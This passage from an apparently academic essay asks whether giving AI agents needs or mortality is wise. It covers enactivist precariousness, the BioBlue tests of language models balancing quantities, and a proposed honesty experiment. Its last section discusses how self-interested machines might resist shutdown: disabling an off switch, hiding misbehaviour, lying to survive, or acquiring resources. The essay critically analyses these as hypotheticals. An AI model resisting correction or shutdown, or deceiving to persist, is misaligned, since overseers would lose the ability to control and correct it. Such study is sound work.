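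The last column follows from the set-up, since health can't carry over if the program restores it. The column before it is more informative because it shows that the agents' social skills worked just as well when they had nothing lasting to lose. But the agents had all learned those skills while mortal, so the comparison can't show what an agent would learn if it had never faced death.

### Should an enactivist accept a designed death?

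The problem isn't that somebody designed the agent's death. If a geneticist bred a fly to die within a day, the fly would still be precarious, because its body would consist of processes that keep one another going.

Chen and Chen's agent has no such processes. It dies only because a rule ends its life when its health score reaches zero. It can plan just as well with 1 unit of health as with 350. Like the robot on the table, it has a limit that someone else imposed.

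An enactivist should therefore accept that the agent has something like adaptivity, because it responds to a threat to its continuation, but should deny that it is precarious. Chen and Chen largely agree, describing self-production and norms that come from a system's own organisation as a stronger standard than the one they tested. They plan to try a physical body that suffers irreversible damage. The damage would then be real, but the machine still would not produce itself.

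A functionalist has less reason to care whether the agent's death is genuine. The agent's remaining life plays a consistent role in its choices, so it has at least a simple goal either way.

### Language models with quantities to balance

A simpler idea is to describe needs to a language model and let it meet them. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep quantities in balance over 100 steps.

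In one task, a model had to keep two independent quantities near their targets. At each step it could add to either, and each also changed at random by between −5 and +3. The average change was −1, so adding about one unit per step would hold a quantity roughly steady. The model earned a point for every unit it added, but if a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, it lost ten points for every unit of that distance. With a quantity 15 units too high, the model would earn 5 points by adding 5 more, but it would already be losing 150 for the existing excess.

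The models often did well for tens of steps, then kept increasing one quantity while neglecting the other. This happened even though they were shown their penalties and had plenty of room left in their context. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were partly imitating their own earlier actions. With only one quantity, the models could wait and add nothing, but with two they had trouble doing so.

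The experiment provides little evidence about vulnerability, because nothing happened to the model itself when a quantity went wrong. It does show that a model can understand a need and serve it competently for a while without being governed by it. Larger and newer models may do better, but that improvement would not come from giving them something to lose.

### The missing comparison

These designs show that machines can regulate an internal quantity and change their tactics to protect it. None of them tests whether having something to lose helps a machine keep any other value, such as honesty.

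Chen and Chen's agent had only one value, its remaining life. It couldn't lose that value because they had fixed the formula for it, but it could change how it treated its partners. When it met a partner that responded in the opposite way to the others, it gradually switched to whatever worked, which extended its life by more than three encounters.

A better test would begin with agents that had all learned to tell the truth. Some would then accumulate damage while others had their health restored after every encounter, and both groups would face situations in which lying could gain them protection. If vulnerability stabilises values in general, the agents that accumulated damage should stay honest for longer. But if they judged actions as Chen and Chen's agent does, they would start lying as soon as doing so helped them live longer.

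### Would such a machine resist being switched off?

The main objection to giving machines needs is that they would then have a reason to protect themselves against people. Cannon quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks there is "no need to build self-preservation in" because almost any goal already gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. For example, a robot with the goal of fetching coffee can't do so if it has been switched off.

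Building in self-preservation would make the problem worse, however. A robot that values its own continuation still has a reason to resist shutdown after the coffee has arrived, when the coffee robot no longer does. Chen and Chen's agent can't resist anyone, but only because none of its four actions would let it. If it had a fifth action that prolonged its life by disabling an off switch, its method of choosing would favour that action.

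Man and colleagues raise this worry themselves and suggest empathy as the solution, because a machine that felt its own interests could also learn to feel those of others. But empathy doesn't guarantee that the machine would put others' interests first. A kind person may still fight off a surgeon who wants their heart for another patient. The experiment with paired agents also suggests that designers would have to build in concern for others.

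Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent, so this argument is a conjecture.

They also expect mortal agents to avoid drastic actions, because such agents would learn that some mistakes can't be undone. That caution would be useful in a machine that controlled a dam. But on their account death is the most irreversible change, so the same caution would give the machine a reason to resist being switched off. Crable makes the related point that a machine that expects to be shut down for misbehaving may learn to hide what it does. A machine that values its own survival would have even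 more reason to learn this.

Limited needs might reduce the danger. A robot whose goal is to keep its battery between 40% and 60% full has no use for a bigger charge, unlike a machine whose goal is always to have more of something. But if the robot must also be sure of staying in that range for a hundred years, it may have reason to acquire its own power station and guard it. Maximising empowerment, an agent's influence over its own future, is riskier still because no amount of influence is enough to meet the goal.

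Dependence on people offers some protection, because a machine that needs technicians to repair it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, at least until it can get repairs another way. But a machine that was precarious in the full enactivist sense would have to make and replace its own parts, so it would no longer need the technicians.
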